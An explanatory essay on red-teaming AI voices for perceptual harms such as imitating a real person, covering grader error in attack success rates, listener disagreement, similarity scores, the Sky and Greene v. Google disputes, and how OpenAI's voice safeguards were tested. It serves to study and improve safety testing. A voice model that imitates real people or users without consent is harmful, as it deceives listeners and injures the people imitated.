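# Red teaming for harms that depend on human perceptual judgment

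## What is a perceptual harm, and why is it hard to red team?

Red teaming is the search for harmful outputs from an AI system, before or after its release. The name comes from the US military, which used it in the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security later adopted it for specialists who play the attacker. In AI, red teams often look for "inputs that induce undesirable behaviour in a model or system", according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

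In a typical exercise, testers try to elicit bad outputs. A grader, either a person or software, then labels each output as a violation or not, and the team reports the share of violations, often called the "attack success rate". Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that can speak, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of it, and software or people then labelled outputs by criteria such as "violation of policy or not" (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Some exercises skip the counting because a single bad output proves that a flaw exists, but measuring a rate requires a grader the team can trust.

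Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out how a grader's mistakes pass into the reported rate. A grader can miss a violation that exists, or raise a false alarm over one that does not. Let α be the true share of violating outputs, m the share of violations that the grader misses, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is then

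(1 − m) α + f (1 − α).

In one example, two systems each produce violations half the time, and the grader labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet it reports a violation rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader misses 24% of the first system's violations and falsely flags 16% of its harmless outputs, but misses 10% of the second system's violations and falsely flags 30% of its harmless outputs. The calculation assumes that every output has a true label before any grader looks at it.

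### Harms that need a perceiver

A perceptual harm occurs only if people perceive an output in a certain way. For example, a synthetic voice harms an actor by imitation only if listeners think it sounds like the actor. The 2024 dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice was about whether it sounded like Scarlett Johansson. In January 2024, a robocall in an AI version of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The impersonation could work only on people who thought the voice sounded like Biden's.

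Some wrongs done with a voice are not perceptual harms. A company that trained a model on an actor's recordings without permission may have wronged the actor even if no listener ever notices, but an auditor can establish that from the training records without playing audio to anyone. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) used the term earlier in a different sense, for the harm people suffer when others suspect them of using AI, as when a freelance writer's work gets lower marks because of the suspicion. That harm can arise whether or not the writer used AI, whereas a perceptual harm as defined here always starts from a system's output.

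Unlike a perceptual harm, malicious code can be tested by running it on an isolated machine and seeing whether it deletes the files. If two testers disagree, one of them has made a mistake, and they can find out which by running the code again. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's red team, describes traditional security flaws as usually reproducible and straightforward to assess, and harmful content as subjective and difficult to measure. That difficulty affects what gets tested. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that match regulatory requirements or that have already caused public controversy.

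A harm can be "subjective" because people disagree about how to define it or because they perceive the same output differently. Feffer and colleagues separated "consentive" risks, where people agree on what the danger is (leaked private data, code with security holes), from "dissentive" ones, where they may disagree about the definition and the level of threat (hate speech). Of the 104 papers they sorted, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Voice likeness fits neither category well. Two people may agree on what imitation means and that nobody should release an imitation of an actor without consent, yet hear different people in the same clip. A developer can narrow a dispute about hate speech by writing a more detailed policy, but a more detailed policy on imitation would not resolve the disagreement between these two listeners.

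The boundary is not sharp. Fake news, for example, does damage mainly when readers believe it, so grading it involves guessing how they will interpret it.

### What breaks when the label is a perception

Grading is unreliable even for plain text. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated graders from published red-teaming studies on identical responses from two language models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some of the spread came from different definitions of harm, and some from mistakes. One classifier flagged 34 responses from one model that the human labeler did not, and 32 of them looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Anyone who reads those responses can see that the classifier was wrong. The first author did all the human labeling alone, but can defend each label by pointing to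 the text.

A listener who hears a resemblance between two voices has nothing to point to as proof. Suppose that 40% of the public would hear a certain actor in a voice. A tester picked at random from that public has a 60% chance of hearing no resemblance, and there is about a 22% chance that three such testers would all hear none (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A red team that approves the voice because one colleague hears no resemblance is relying on a sample of one, and that colleague probably wasn't picked at random from the public.

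In automated red teaming, the "judge" is usually a model that grades outputs and the "target" is the AI system under attack, as in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). For perceptual harms, it is more useful to reserve "judge" for a person who makes a perceptual judgment (for sound, a listener). The "target person" is the real person whose likeness the system may have imitated, and the "candidate voice" is the AI-generated voice under test.

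The second problem is that a candidate voice has no correct answer to check listeners' judgments against. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports a study in which 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether both voices belonged to the same person. When both recordings were of real people, there was a right answer. The median listener said "same" for every pair from one speaker, and for 11.1% of pairs from two different speakers with similar voices. When one recording was real and the other was an AI clone of the same speaker, the median was 83.3%. "Same" is not obviously a mistake there, because the clone copies the person's voice and the listener has noticed the likeness, even though the clone is not the person. A candidate voice that resembles an actor by accident is a harder case still, because there is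 no source speaker for the listener to identify correctly.

The terms "miss" and "false alarm" therefore have a clear meaning only when the tester already knows the correct answer. In voice comparison, a miss means failing to detect a real match, and a false alarm means reporting a match that doesn't exist. To measure how often judges raise false alarms about a particular person, a tester needs control voices of the same general type as the candidate voice that are known not to imitate that person. The 11.1% in Barrington and colleagues' experiment is a control rate of this kind, although their listeners compared two recordings rather than recognising anyone from memory.

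Software looks like a way round the missing key. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a recording to represent the speaker's voice. A similarity score says how close two embeddings are, usually as the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Barrington and colleagues used 192-number embeddings to find, for each speaker in their collection, the most similar other speaker. These nearest neighbours had an average score of 0.6, yet they were the pairs that the median listener called the same person only 11.1% of the time. So a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of people will hear a match, and somebody has to ask people before the number says anything about perception. (Forensic examiners face a related task when they turn scores into likelihood ratios, which state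 how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival.)

The result also depends on who listens. In a short recording that spread widely in 2018, some people heard the word "Laurel" and others heard "Yanny". Gwilliams and Wallisch (2020), in *Immediate ambiguity resolution in speech perception based on prior acoustic experience*, surveyed roughly 8,000 people about it. Older listeners heard "Laurel" more often, which is consistent with age-related loss of high-frequency hearing. So did people with names like Laura or Lauren, while those with names like Jenny leaned towards "Yanny". Results also differed slightly between headphones and loudspeakers. The clip tests which word people hear, not which speaker, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to judgments of voice likeness. It does show that honest, attentive listeners can hear the same recording differently.

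Judgments of likeness also depend on whether the listener already knows the target person's voice. Someone who has never heard the actor cannot recognize the actor's voice in a clip, while a listener who knows it well may notice what is wrong with the copy. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that a clone that fools strangers will be less convincing to people who know the original voice well.

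What listeners hear or read beforehand also affects what they perceive. *Putting Laurel and Yanny in context* describes an experiment with more than 500 participants in which changing the preceding sound made people hear "Laurel" where they had heard "Yanny". The wording of the question can also limit the answers. The popular survey asked which of two words the clip was, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2018) pointed out that this excluded every other interpretation.

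Instructions affect red teaming in general. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with differently worded instructions. Success rates changed with how long the instructions were, whether they included examples and how precisely they named the risk. The paper calls results reported without their instructions "uninterpretable". Its red teamers were AI agents writing attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about human listeners. But a judge who knows that the developer is worried about one particular actor has been given a much stronger hint than any of those agents.

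### Two kinds of disagreement

Some disagreement between judges is error, as when a listener was distracted, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Other disagreement remains when everybody has done the task properly. In research on labelling text to train language models, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation error, where people assign a label for invalid reasons, from human label variation, where they assign different labels for valid reasons. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates noise, which better instructions can reduce, from signal, which is worth recording. Valid disagreement can be more common than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted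 for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

For a perceptual harm, differences in what people hear are part of what is being measured. If four people in ten hear the actor, a majority vote records "no" and loses that result. Red teamers could therefore replace the true label that the grading formula assumes with an estimate of the share of a stated audience that would hear the target person under stated listening conditions. Each judge's answer would then be one observation of that share.

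Error still has to be removed first, and listening studies have ways to do this. Barrington and colleagues planted recordings that told the listener which answer to select, and dropped anyone who got one wrong. Gwilliams and Wallisch discarded the answers of 712 people who said their own data were unreliable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators explain each label and then judge whether the explanations were valid, but that suits text better than sound, since few people can explain why a voice reminds them of someone. A more practical check, again a proposal, is to play the same clip to the same judge twice under the same conditions. A changed answer suggests noise, while disagreement between judges who each repeat their own answers suggests a real difference in what they hear. Poor loudspeakers are a defect if the test is meant to represent people with headphones, but a realistic condition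 if the public will hear the voice on cheap phones.

### Ten listeners and one actor

Suppose a developer plays a candidate voice to ten people and asks whether it reminds them of anyone. If four of them independently name the same actor, has the voice failed?

The developer cannot decide from the count alone. With only ten listeners, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) for the share in the wider audience runs from about 17% to 69%, and that assumes the ten are a random sample of the audience. So the developer also needs to know who the listeners were. If five had never heard the actor speak, the four who named the actor came from the five who could have recognised the voice, and the rate among familiar listeners was 80% rather than 40%. If all ten were devoted fans, the figure may overstate what the public would hear. If someone had mentioned the actor in the corridor, the four answers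 were not independent.

The next step is to measure how often similar listeners name this actor for other voices. Suppose ten of them hear a control voice of the same sex, age and accent, and three name the actor. The four who named the actor for the candidate voice then look unremarkable, perhaps because this actor is the first famous person who comes to mind for that type of voice. If nobody names the actor for the control, the likeness looks much more specific to the candidate, though the sample is still small. If the two voices were equally likely to prompt the name, all four namings would be for the candidate about 4% of the time by chance. A single control voice may also happen to be unusually unlike the actor, so it is better to use several.

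Finally, testing with more listeners won't show how much harm a 40% rate does, because that depends on how the voice is used. If the voice reads an advertisement to a million people, 400,000 of them may think that the actor endorses the product. If it reads out stock levels in a warehouse, it reaches a few dozen people, who may not care whom it resembles. If a caller uses a voice to imitate a relative and ask for money, even a 5% rate could be far too high, because the caller can dial thousands of numbers and needs only a few people to believe it.

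## What have developers and disputing parties tested so far?

Two public disputes have been about whether a company's synthetic voice sounds like a particular real person. In both, experts used software to compare recordings, and none of them published a test on listeners. OpenAI has also released results from its own voice tests, but the figures mostly measure whether a model keeps to its assigned voice.

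### OpenAI's Sky voice

OpenAI launched Sky in September 2023 as one of five voices for ChatGPT. In May 2024, after the company demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant, the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that Sky was "eerily similar" to her own voice. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports Johansson's statement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had twice asked to license her voice, most recently two days before the demonstration, and that she had declined. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson voices a computer operating system. OpenAI then paused Sky.

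OpenAI said it had hired a different actress months before Altman first approached Johansson, and that it was withholding the actress's name to protect her privacy and safety. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reports that the company chose its five voices from more than 400 submissions over five months. The Washington Post supported OpenAI's central claim with documents, recordings, and accounts from casting directors and the actress's agent. Altman also denied that the voice was Johansson's or was meant to be.

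If this account is right, OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice, but someone at the company may still have preferred an actress who sounded like her. Mira Murati, the executive in charge of casting, told NPR that she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people made the comparison. It was still unknown whether Altman had ever suggested Johansson to the casting team. Even if OpenAI hired a different actress, users may have heard a resemblance, since one person can sound like another without trying to.

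At NPR's request, a speech lab at Arizona State University used several AI models that measure voice similarity to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. Sky was more expressive and slightly higher in pitch, while Johansson was slightly breathier. The researchers also estimated that a vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) of the same length would produce both voices. This is weak evidence of a specific likeness, because vocal tract length varies with body size and many women will share Johansson's. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

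The 98% is a rank among 600 actresses, so about a dozen were closer to Sky than Johansson was, often including Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell in the models' rankings. Any voice, including one that has never drawn a complaint, has about a dozen of these actresses in its top 2%.

The result is still some evidence, because the public had singled out Johansson before the researchers ranked the actresses. An actress picked at random beforehand would have had only a 2% chance of ranking so high. But people named Johansson because they heard a likeness, so the ranking mainly confirms that the software detected something listeners had also noticed. It doesn't show why they named her rather than Hathaway. The film, and Altman's reference to it, may have influenced them as much as the sound of the voice.

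The rank also depends on who was in the pool. Suppose that only 100 of the 600 actresses resembled Sky in age and accent, and that all 100 were closer to Sky than the other 500. Johansson, in about 13th place, would then be closer than 88% of the others in that group, which is much less striking than 98%. NPR's report does not describe how the researchers chose the pool.

### Why a second analysis found no match

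DeepMedia, which sells deepfake detection, ran its own comparison and gave IT Brew a file showing no evidence of a match between Sky and Johansson. Its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, judged it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice. He said the company's software had an advantage because it was trained on synthetic voices as well as real ones. IT Brew published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close Sky came to a match.

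The two analyses can both be correct because they tested different things. Arizona State compared Johansson's similarity to Sky with that of other actresses, while DeepMedia tested whether the two recordings matched. In an invented example, if most actresses score between 0.1 and 0.3 against Sky, Johansson scores 0.45, and a match requires a score above 0.6, then Johansson is closer than nearly everyone else but still doesn't match. A hired actress who happens to sound somewhat like Johansson would produce this pattern. Berisha's conclusion that the voices were probably not identical is compatible with Gupta's.

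Neither analysis estimated what share of listeners would have thought of Johansson on hearing Sky, which is the result needed to assess a perceptual harm. Gupta's finding concerns cloning, but a voice can remind people of an actor without being a clone.

Both analyses would also have been easier to interpret with a deliberate imitation for comparison. Peter Marreck, a software engineer, came close to supplying one when he cloned Johansson's voice with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs and put the clone beside Sky in an audio file. A future analysis could score the candidate voice, a deliberate clone, and several control voices of the same type for similarity to the target person's voice. Suppose the clone scored 0.8 and the candidate 0.45. If the controls averaged 0.4, the candidate would look like an ordinary member of its type, but if they averaged 0.1, its score would need an explanation.

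### Greene v. Google

The second dispute concerns NotebookLM, a Google product that turns a user's documents into a podcast with a male and a female synthetic host. David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on US public radio, from 2012 to 2020, when it had about 13 million listeners. In the autumn of 2024 a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. "It sounds very much like you!" the colleague wrote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice, but now he says Google stole* (2026). Friends, relatives and other co-workers asked the same thing. Mike Pesca, a podcast host who had worked with Greene, said he recognised the voice immediately and assumed Google had paid for it.

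On 23 January 2026 Greene sued Google in a California state court, alleging in his *Complaint* (2026) that it deliberately made the male host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners took the voice for his. Google called the allegations baseless and said that the voice came from "a paid professional actor Google hired". Like OpenAI's answer about Sky, this reply concerns the origin of the voice. It could be entirely true and the voice could still have sounded like Greene to his acquaintances, as they say it did.

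Their reports have some strengths as evidence, because the listeners knew Greene's voice well and at least some of them thought of him without prompting. Pesca did so on first hearing the product. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote in October 2024, more than a year before the lawsuit, that one of the voices "sounded eerily like" Greene.

The reports can't be used to estimate what share of listeners who knew Greene's voice heard a resemblance, because those who heard none had no reason to email him. If 150 people wrote to him, and 300 people who knew his voice had tried NotebookLM, then at least half of them heard a resemblance. If 15,000 had tried it, the share could be as low as 1%.

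Other users guessed online that the voice was Leo Laporte's, a former technology podcaster, or that it came from *Armchair Expert*, a comedy podcast that Dax Shepard co-hosts. These guesses fit a suggestion by Adam Eisgrau, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, that NotebookLM may have learned the delivery of an archetypal presenter. They don't rule out a specific likeness to Greene, because a voice could remind many people of radio hosts in general and still remind those who know Greene of him. Playing control voices to Greene's former colleagues could show whether they hear a likeness to him or only to radio hosts in general.

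The complaint also includes recordings so that people can judge the resemblance for themselves, but the comparison is poor. It pairs two clips from Greene's podcast with NotebookLM's audio summaries of the same clips. Listeners hear two voices discussing the same political stories in a similar format, which may make the voices seem more alike than they are. Listeners also know whose voice they are supposed to hear. A fairer comparison would use unrelated topics and include other presenters whom listeners could pick instead.

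### What the 53% to 60% can mean

Greene also consulted a company, unnamed in the complaint, that searches the internet for deepfakes. It compared the NotebookLM voice with recordings from two of his programmes and reported a "confidence rating of 53-60%" that Google had trained the software on his voice. The scale runs from −100% to 100%, and the company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

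Judging from an exhibit to the complaint, the company's "confidence" percentages appear to be cosine similarity scores multiplied by 100. The exhibit lists similarity scores between Greene and the NotebookLM voice from four speaker models, and they range from 0.53 to 0.61.

If the score can be negative, it is not a probability, so a score of 0.53 does not mean a 53% chance that the voices match. The Philadelphia Inquirer explained that a score above zero means the voices are similar and a score below zero means they are probably different. By that rule, another public radio host in the exhibit, with scores of 0.08 and 0.14, would also count as similar to the NotebookLM voice, yet the complaint describes the other hosts as showing "little to no similarity".

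The score cannot show what Google used for training, because the software only compares two recordings. If Google hired an actor who naturally sounds like Greene, the score could be 0.6 even with no recordings of Greene in the training data. The score could also be close to zero if Google trained a model on thousands of speakers, including Greene, and then gave the host a quite different voice. The complaint alleges both that the samples come from the same speaker and that Google trained on Greene's voice, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

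A score of this size is not enough to support even the claim that the speaker is the same. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, pairs of different people with similar voices also averaged 0.6. Different models produce different scales, so their 0.6 may not be equivalent to the 0.6 in Greene's exhibit. But the comparison shows that two different people can receive a score in this range.

The exhibit supports a narrower claim: by these measures, the NotebookLM voice was clearly closer to Greene than to the handful of other public radio hosts the company tested, none of whom scored above 0.35. This comparison is better than reporting Greene's score alone, but the company seems to have picked these hosts because they worked for the same network, not because they sounded like Greene. One of them scored 0.35 in one recording and 0.28 in another, so the choice of recording alone changed the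 result by 0.07. The gap between 0.35 and 0.53 is larger than that, but a few colleagues are a small sample of American men who present podcasts for a living.

The company would have needed at least two more sets of scores to interpret the range of 0.53 to 0.61. Comparing genuine recordings of Greene with each other would show how each model scores the same speaker. Comparing the NotebookLM host with a larger group of male presenters with similar voices would show how often an unrelated person scores as high as Greene did. The likeness would be unusual if 1 in 200 did, but not if 1 in 10 did.

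### Where the case stands

Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026, arguing that it was really about copying recordings and so belonged under copyright law. On 23 July Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he held that Greene's claims "are fundamentally about the program's outputs", meaning the likeness in the voice, and that any copying was only a means of producing it. Breyer compared the case to Bette Midler's 1980s suit against Ford over a commercial in which a hired singer imitated her, and he saw no reason to treat an AI imitation differently from a human one.

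Google then filed a demurrer, asking the state court to dismiss the case on the ground that the complaint gives no legal basis for a lawsuit even if every fact alleged in it is true. On 29 October, Coats (2026) reported in the trade publication Radio Ink that a judge had overruled the demurrer (*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The case can therefore go ahead, but the ruling does not decide whether the voice resembles Greene's, because the judge had to assume the alleged facts were true.

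Training records alone will probably not resolve the dispute, because the claims rest on the output. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the Washington Post that Greene need not prove that Google trained on his voice, but would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his for it to affect his reputation or opportunities. The forensic score in the complaint is not evidence of what listeners assume. The emails are, but they come only from people who chose to write.

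### What OpenAI's own tests cover

Developers can test a voice before anyone complains. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a safeguard against "unauthorized voice generation". During testing, the model had occasionally started imitating the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few preset voices made with voice actors. It also added a classifier that checks the output as the model generates it and blocks it if the speaker no longer matches the chosen preset.

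OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in its other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on various human recordings. It reported that the classifier caught every departure in the test (a recall of 1.0). About one alarm in 25 was false in English (a precision of 0.96), and about one in 20 in other languages (0.95).

The card does not give the number of recordings behind the perfect result. If a classifier misses none of the n departures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is about 6% for 50 departures and 0.3% for 1,000. OpenAI also limits the claim to "meaningful" departures, without saying how large a departure has to be. The card does not mention any test of a voice that differs only slightly from the preset, which would be the hardest case.

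The precision figures depend on how many departures OpenAI put in the test. If half of the English conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 implies that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal conversations. If a tenth did, it wrongly stopped about 0.5%. Departures are much rarer in actual use. If one conversation in 1,000 contains one, then even at the lower rate the classifier would stop nearly five normal conversations for each one it was right to stop. That many wrong stops may be acceptable to prevent impersonation. OpenAI acknowledged that it was ending some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

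Most of the card's other tests could not have detected a likeness to an actor's voice. Outside the voice-cloning evaluation, OpenAI scored only the text of the model's answers, and a sentence has the same transcript whether it is spoken in a neutral voice or an actor's.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (8 July 2026) covers a newer generation of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external red teamers tested the models in several languages, with the filters around them switched off. They began with versions that had no safety training and did two more rounds as the safeguards improved. The categories include impersonation, speaker identification and "child-coded voice".

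The card's only result on impersonation is that early testing found the models already complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation. The company therefore concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card doesn't give the number of testers or attempts, or describe how testers decided whether a voice was an impersonation. Its tables of scores cover up to eight categories, from self-harm to gore, but not impersonation. The conclusion may well be correct, but a few testers relying on their own ears could easily have missed a likeness.

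"Child-coded voice" is harder to interpret. It could refer to users who sound like children, in which case the test is about how the model treats them. It could also refer to a model that sounds like a child, which would be a perceptual harm because a synthetic voice has only the age that people hear in it. The card does not define the term or report results for it.

### An approved voice can still resemble someone

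The GPT-4o classifier checks whether the output matches a preset voice, so it cannot detect whether the preset itself resembles a real person's voice. Sky was one of OpenAI's approved voices. If Sky had been on the classifier's list, even perfect precision and recall would not have stopped it from allowing speech that reminded listeners of Johansson.

The classifier makes a likeness test more practical. A developer with five preset voices can play all five to a panel of listeners, which would be impossible with millions of generated conversations. If the classifier then keeps the model close to the voices the listeners heard, the results should carry over to most of what the model produces. This is a proposal, and its weakness is that a voice may resemble someone only in certain moods or styles of speech. Arizona State's researchers found Sky much more expressive than Johansson's normal speaking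 voice, but closer in expressiveness to her performance in *Her*. Listeners should therefore hear each preset in several styles, including any that users can request.

The developer must also decide whose voices to compare with each preset. OpenAI had an obvious reason to check Johansson, because Altman had tried to hire her, but Google may have had no reason to think of Greene. Software could rank a large collection of public voices by similarity to each preset and produce a shortlist, but the top match should not be treated as a finding, because some voice will always rank first. The collection will also leave people out. A pool of 600 actresses would not have included a radio presenter like Greene, so the developer would still have to ask listeners whom the voice reminds them of, without suggesting names.

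## What should judges be asked?

In the disputes over Sky and NotebookLM, people complained about whose voice they heard, and the companies often responded by saying whom they had hired, which answers a different question. Five questions are easy to confuse, and each needs its own task.

| Question | Task | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Whose recordings did the developer use to make the voice? | Records check | An auditor reads contracts, studio files and lists of training data. Nobody listens to anything. |
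| Do two recordings come from one speaker? | Same-or-different | The judge hears both recordings and answers "same" or "different". |
| How similar do two voices sound? | Rating scale | The judge hears both recordings and picks a point on a scale, such as 1 to 7. |
| Whom, if anyone, does the voice bring to mind? | Open naming | The judge hears one recording and gives a name or says "nobody". The tester suggests no names. |
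| Does the voice sound human or synthetic? | Real-or-AI | The judge hears one recording and chooses between the two. |

### Where the answers differ

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a television commercial for Ford. Her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler, according to Judge Noonan's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). The commercial would have passed a records check, because Hedwig did the singing and the agency had a licence for the song. But if people who knew Midler's voice had been asked the open question "Who is singing?", many would probably have named her.

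People also reason in the other direction, from the sound of a voice to its source. Greene argues in his complaint that his mannerisms could not appear in NotebookLM's podcasts unless Google had trained on recordings of him. But a voice built entirely from Hedwig's recordings might also sound like Midler.

A poor clone has the opposite problem. A records check would identify the person whose recordings went into it, but listeners may hear someone else. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected same-or-different answers from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was an AI clone of the same person, 41% of the answers were "different". Some of this reflects ordinary variation in a person's voice, since listeners also answered "different" 31% of the time for two genuine recordings of one person. For about a quarter of the clone pairs,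 most listeners answered "different", though each pair had only about ten answers, so a few of these majorities may be due to chance.

Tang and Groh point out that listeners may be unable to tell a voice clone from a real recording and still not recognize the person it copies. A good result on a real-or-AI test is therefore not evidence that the clone sounds like that person.

Unrelated people can also have similar voices. Tang and Groh paired real recordings of different speakers who matched in gender, age bracket and broad accent group. Listeners answered "same" 26% of the time, even though no speaker was imitating another. Asking listeners to rate similarity on a scale could give a different result. A woman who can always tell her two brothers apart on the phone would answer "different" every time, but might still rate their voices 6 out of 7 for similarity.

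The scale's labels determine what it measures. The brothers score low on a scale from "certainly different people" to "certainly the same person", which measures how sure the judge is about identity, but high on one from "nothing alike" to "exactly alike", which measures resemblance. Tang and Groh compare their work with the Voice Conversion Challenges, contests for software that makes one person's speech sound like another's. They treat the 7,716 ratings from the 2018 contest, given on a four-point scale, as measuring the same thing as their own same-or-different task. That is reasonable only if the contest's scale was about identity rather than resemblance.

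Unlike the other tasks, open naming depends on how famous the person is. A perfect clone of a little-known voice actor might get "same" from nearly every judge who compared it with a real recording, but bring nobody to mind when played alone. Judges must also supply the names themselves. Tang and Groh asked listeners who the first speaker was and offered four names and "I don't know". This was enough to separate listeners who probably knew the voice from those who didn't, but it could not have shown that a voice reminded people of somebody not on the list.

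Finally, a listener can know that a voice is synthetic and still think it sounds like a particular real person. Everyone who used ChatGPT's Sky voice knew it was software, so even those who heard Scarlett Johansson in it could have correctly answered "AI" if asked whether the voice was human or AI.

### Midler and Waits

Midler sued Ford and the agency. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code lets people recover damages when someone uses their voice without consent. The federal appeals court held that this didn't help Midler, because the section covers only the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But the court recognised a separate claim under California's judge-made law against sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan stressed that this did not make every imitation in an advertisement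 unlawful, and the court sent the case back for trial.

Greene is suing under both the statute and judge-made law, and the two claims may need different evidence. If the statute covers only a person's own voice, Google's training records could matter a great deal to that claim. The claim under judge-made law depends on imitation, which Google could have achieved with a hired actor. The court in *Midler* did not have to decide whether a model trained on someone's recordings produces that person's "voice", because Hedwig was a human singer.

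The *Midler* ruling did not specify what listeners have to think. In 1990, a jury got a more precise question in a case about a radio commercial for Frito-Lay's Doritos corn chips.

 

The singer Tom Waits has a rasping voice and is well known for refusing to do commercials. Frito-Lay's advertising agency hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits, and the commercial aired on more than 250 radio stations. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and an appeals court upheld both awards.

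The trial judge told the jurors that the imitation must be good enough for people who knew Waits's voice to believe he was performing. Reminding those people of Waits, or having a singer they thought sounded like him, was not enough. Under that instruction, a high similarity rating or a name from an open naming test would not prove the claim, so the tester would also have to ask whether the listener believed Waits was performing.

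But the instruction is not settled law. In a footnote to his opinion in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), Judge Boochever notes that the instruction added a requirement of actual confusion to the *Midler* test, and he expresses no view on whether that was right. So a developer can't assume that merely reminding people of a singer is safe.

Waits also sued for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which required the jury to decide whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether he sang in the commercial and whether he endorsed the chips. Several witnesses testified that they had believed the singer was Waits, and the commercial was aimed at men aged 18 to 35, who were also part of his audience. The same jury therefore considered ordinary consumers for this claim and people who knew his voice for the other.

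### Current rules

The main U.S. federal proposal is the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, which would give everyone, famous or not, a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. The bill's definitions don't specify who must be able to identify the person, or how many people must be able to.

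Open naming seems the closest match to "readily identifiable", because identifying a voice means putting a name to it. "Highly realistic" may also call for a real-or-AI test. Hedwig's and Carter's performances would fall outside the bill because no computer generated them. A synthetic voice built from a soundalike's recordings is harder to classify, because the soundalike's friends might identify the soundalike while everyone else identifies the star.

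A company that makes a replica available would generally be liable only if it knew the replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided finding out. If most familiar listeners in a listening test named the same actor, the developer would struggle to claim afterwards that it did not know.

The bill is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, Raw Story reported (*Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

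Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also uses the phrase "readily identifiable". It covers simulations of a voice as well as the actual voice, whether or not a computer made them, so its wording could cover a human soundalike. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed protecting people against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and that proposal was also not limited to celebrities. Only family, friends and colleagues could recognise a private person's voice, so a panel drawn from the public would be useless.

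The case of two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, depends more on records. They allege that the AI company Lovo made and sold clones of their voices. People later revealed to be Lovo employees had hired them through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Lovo argued in 2024 that the actors had not plausibly shown that the voices they heard online were theirs and not synthetic, according to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*. But a voice can be synthetic and still be cloned from an actor's recordings.

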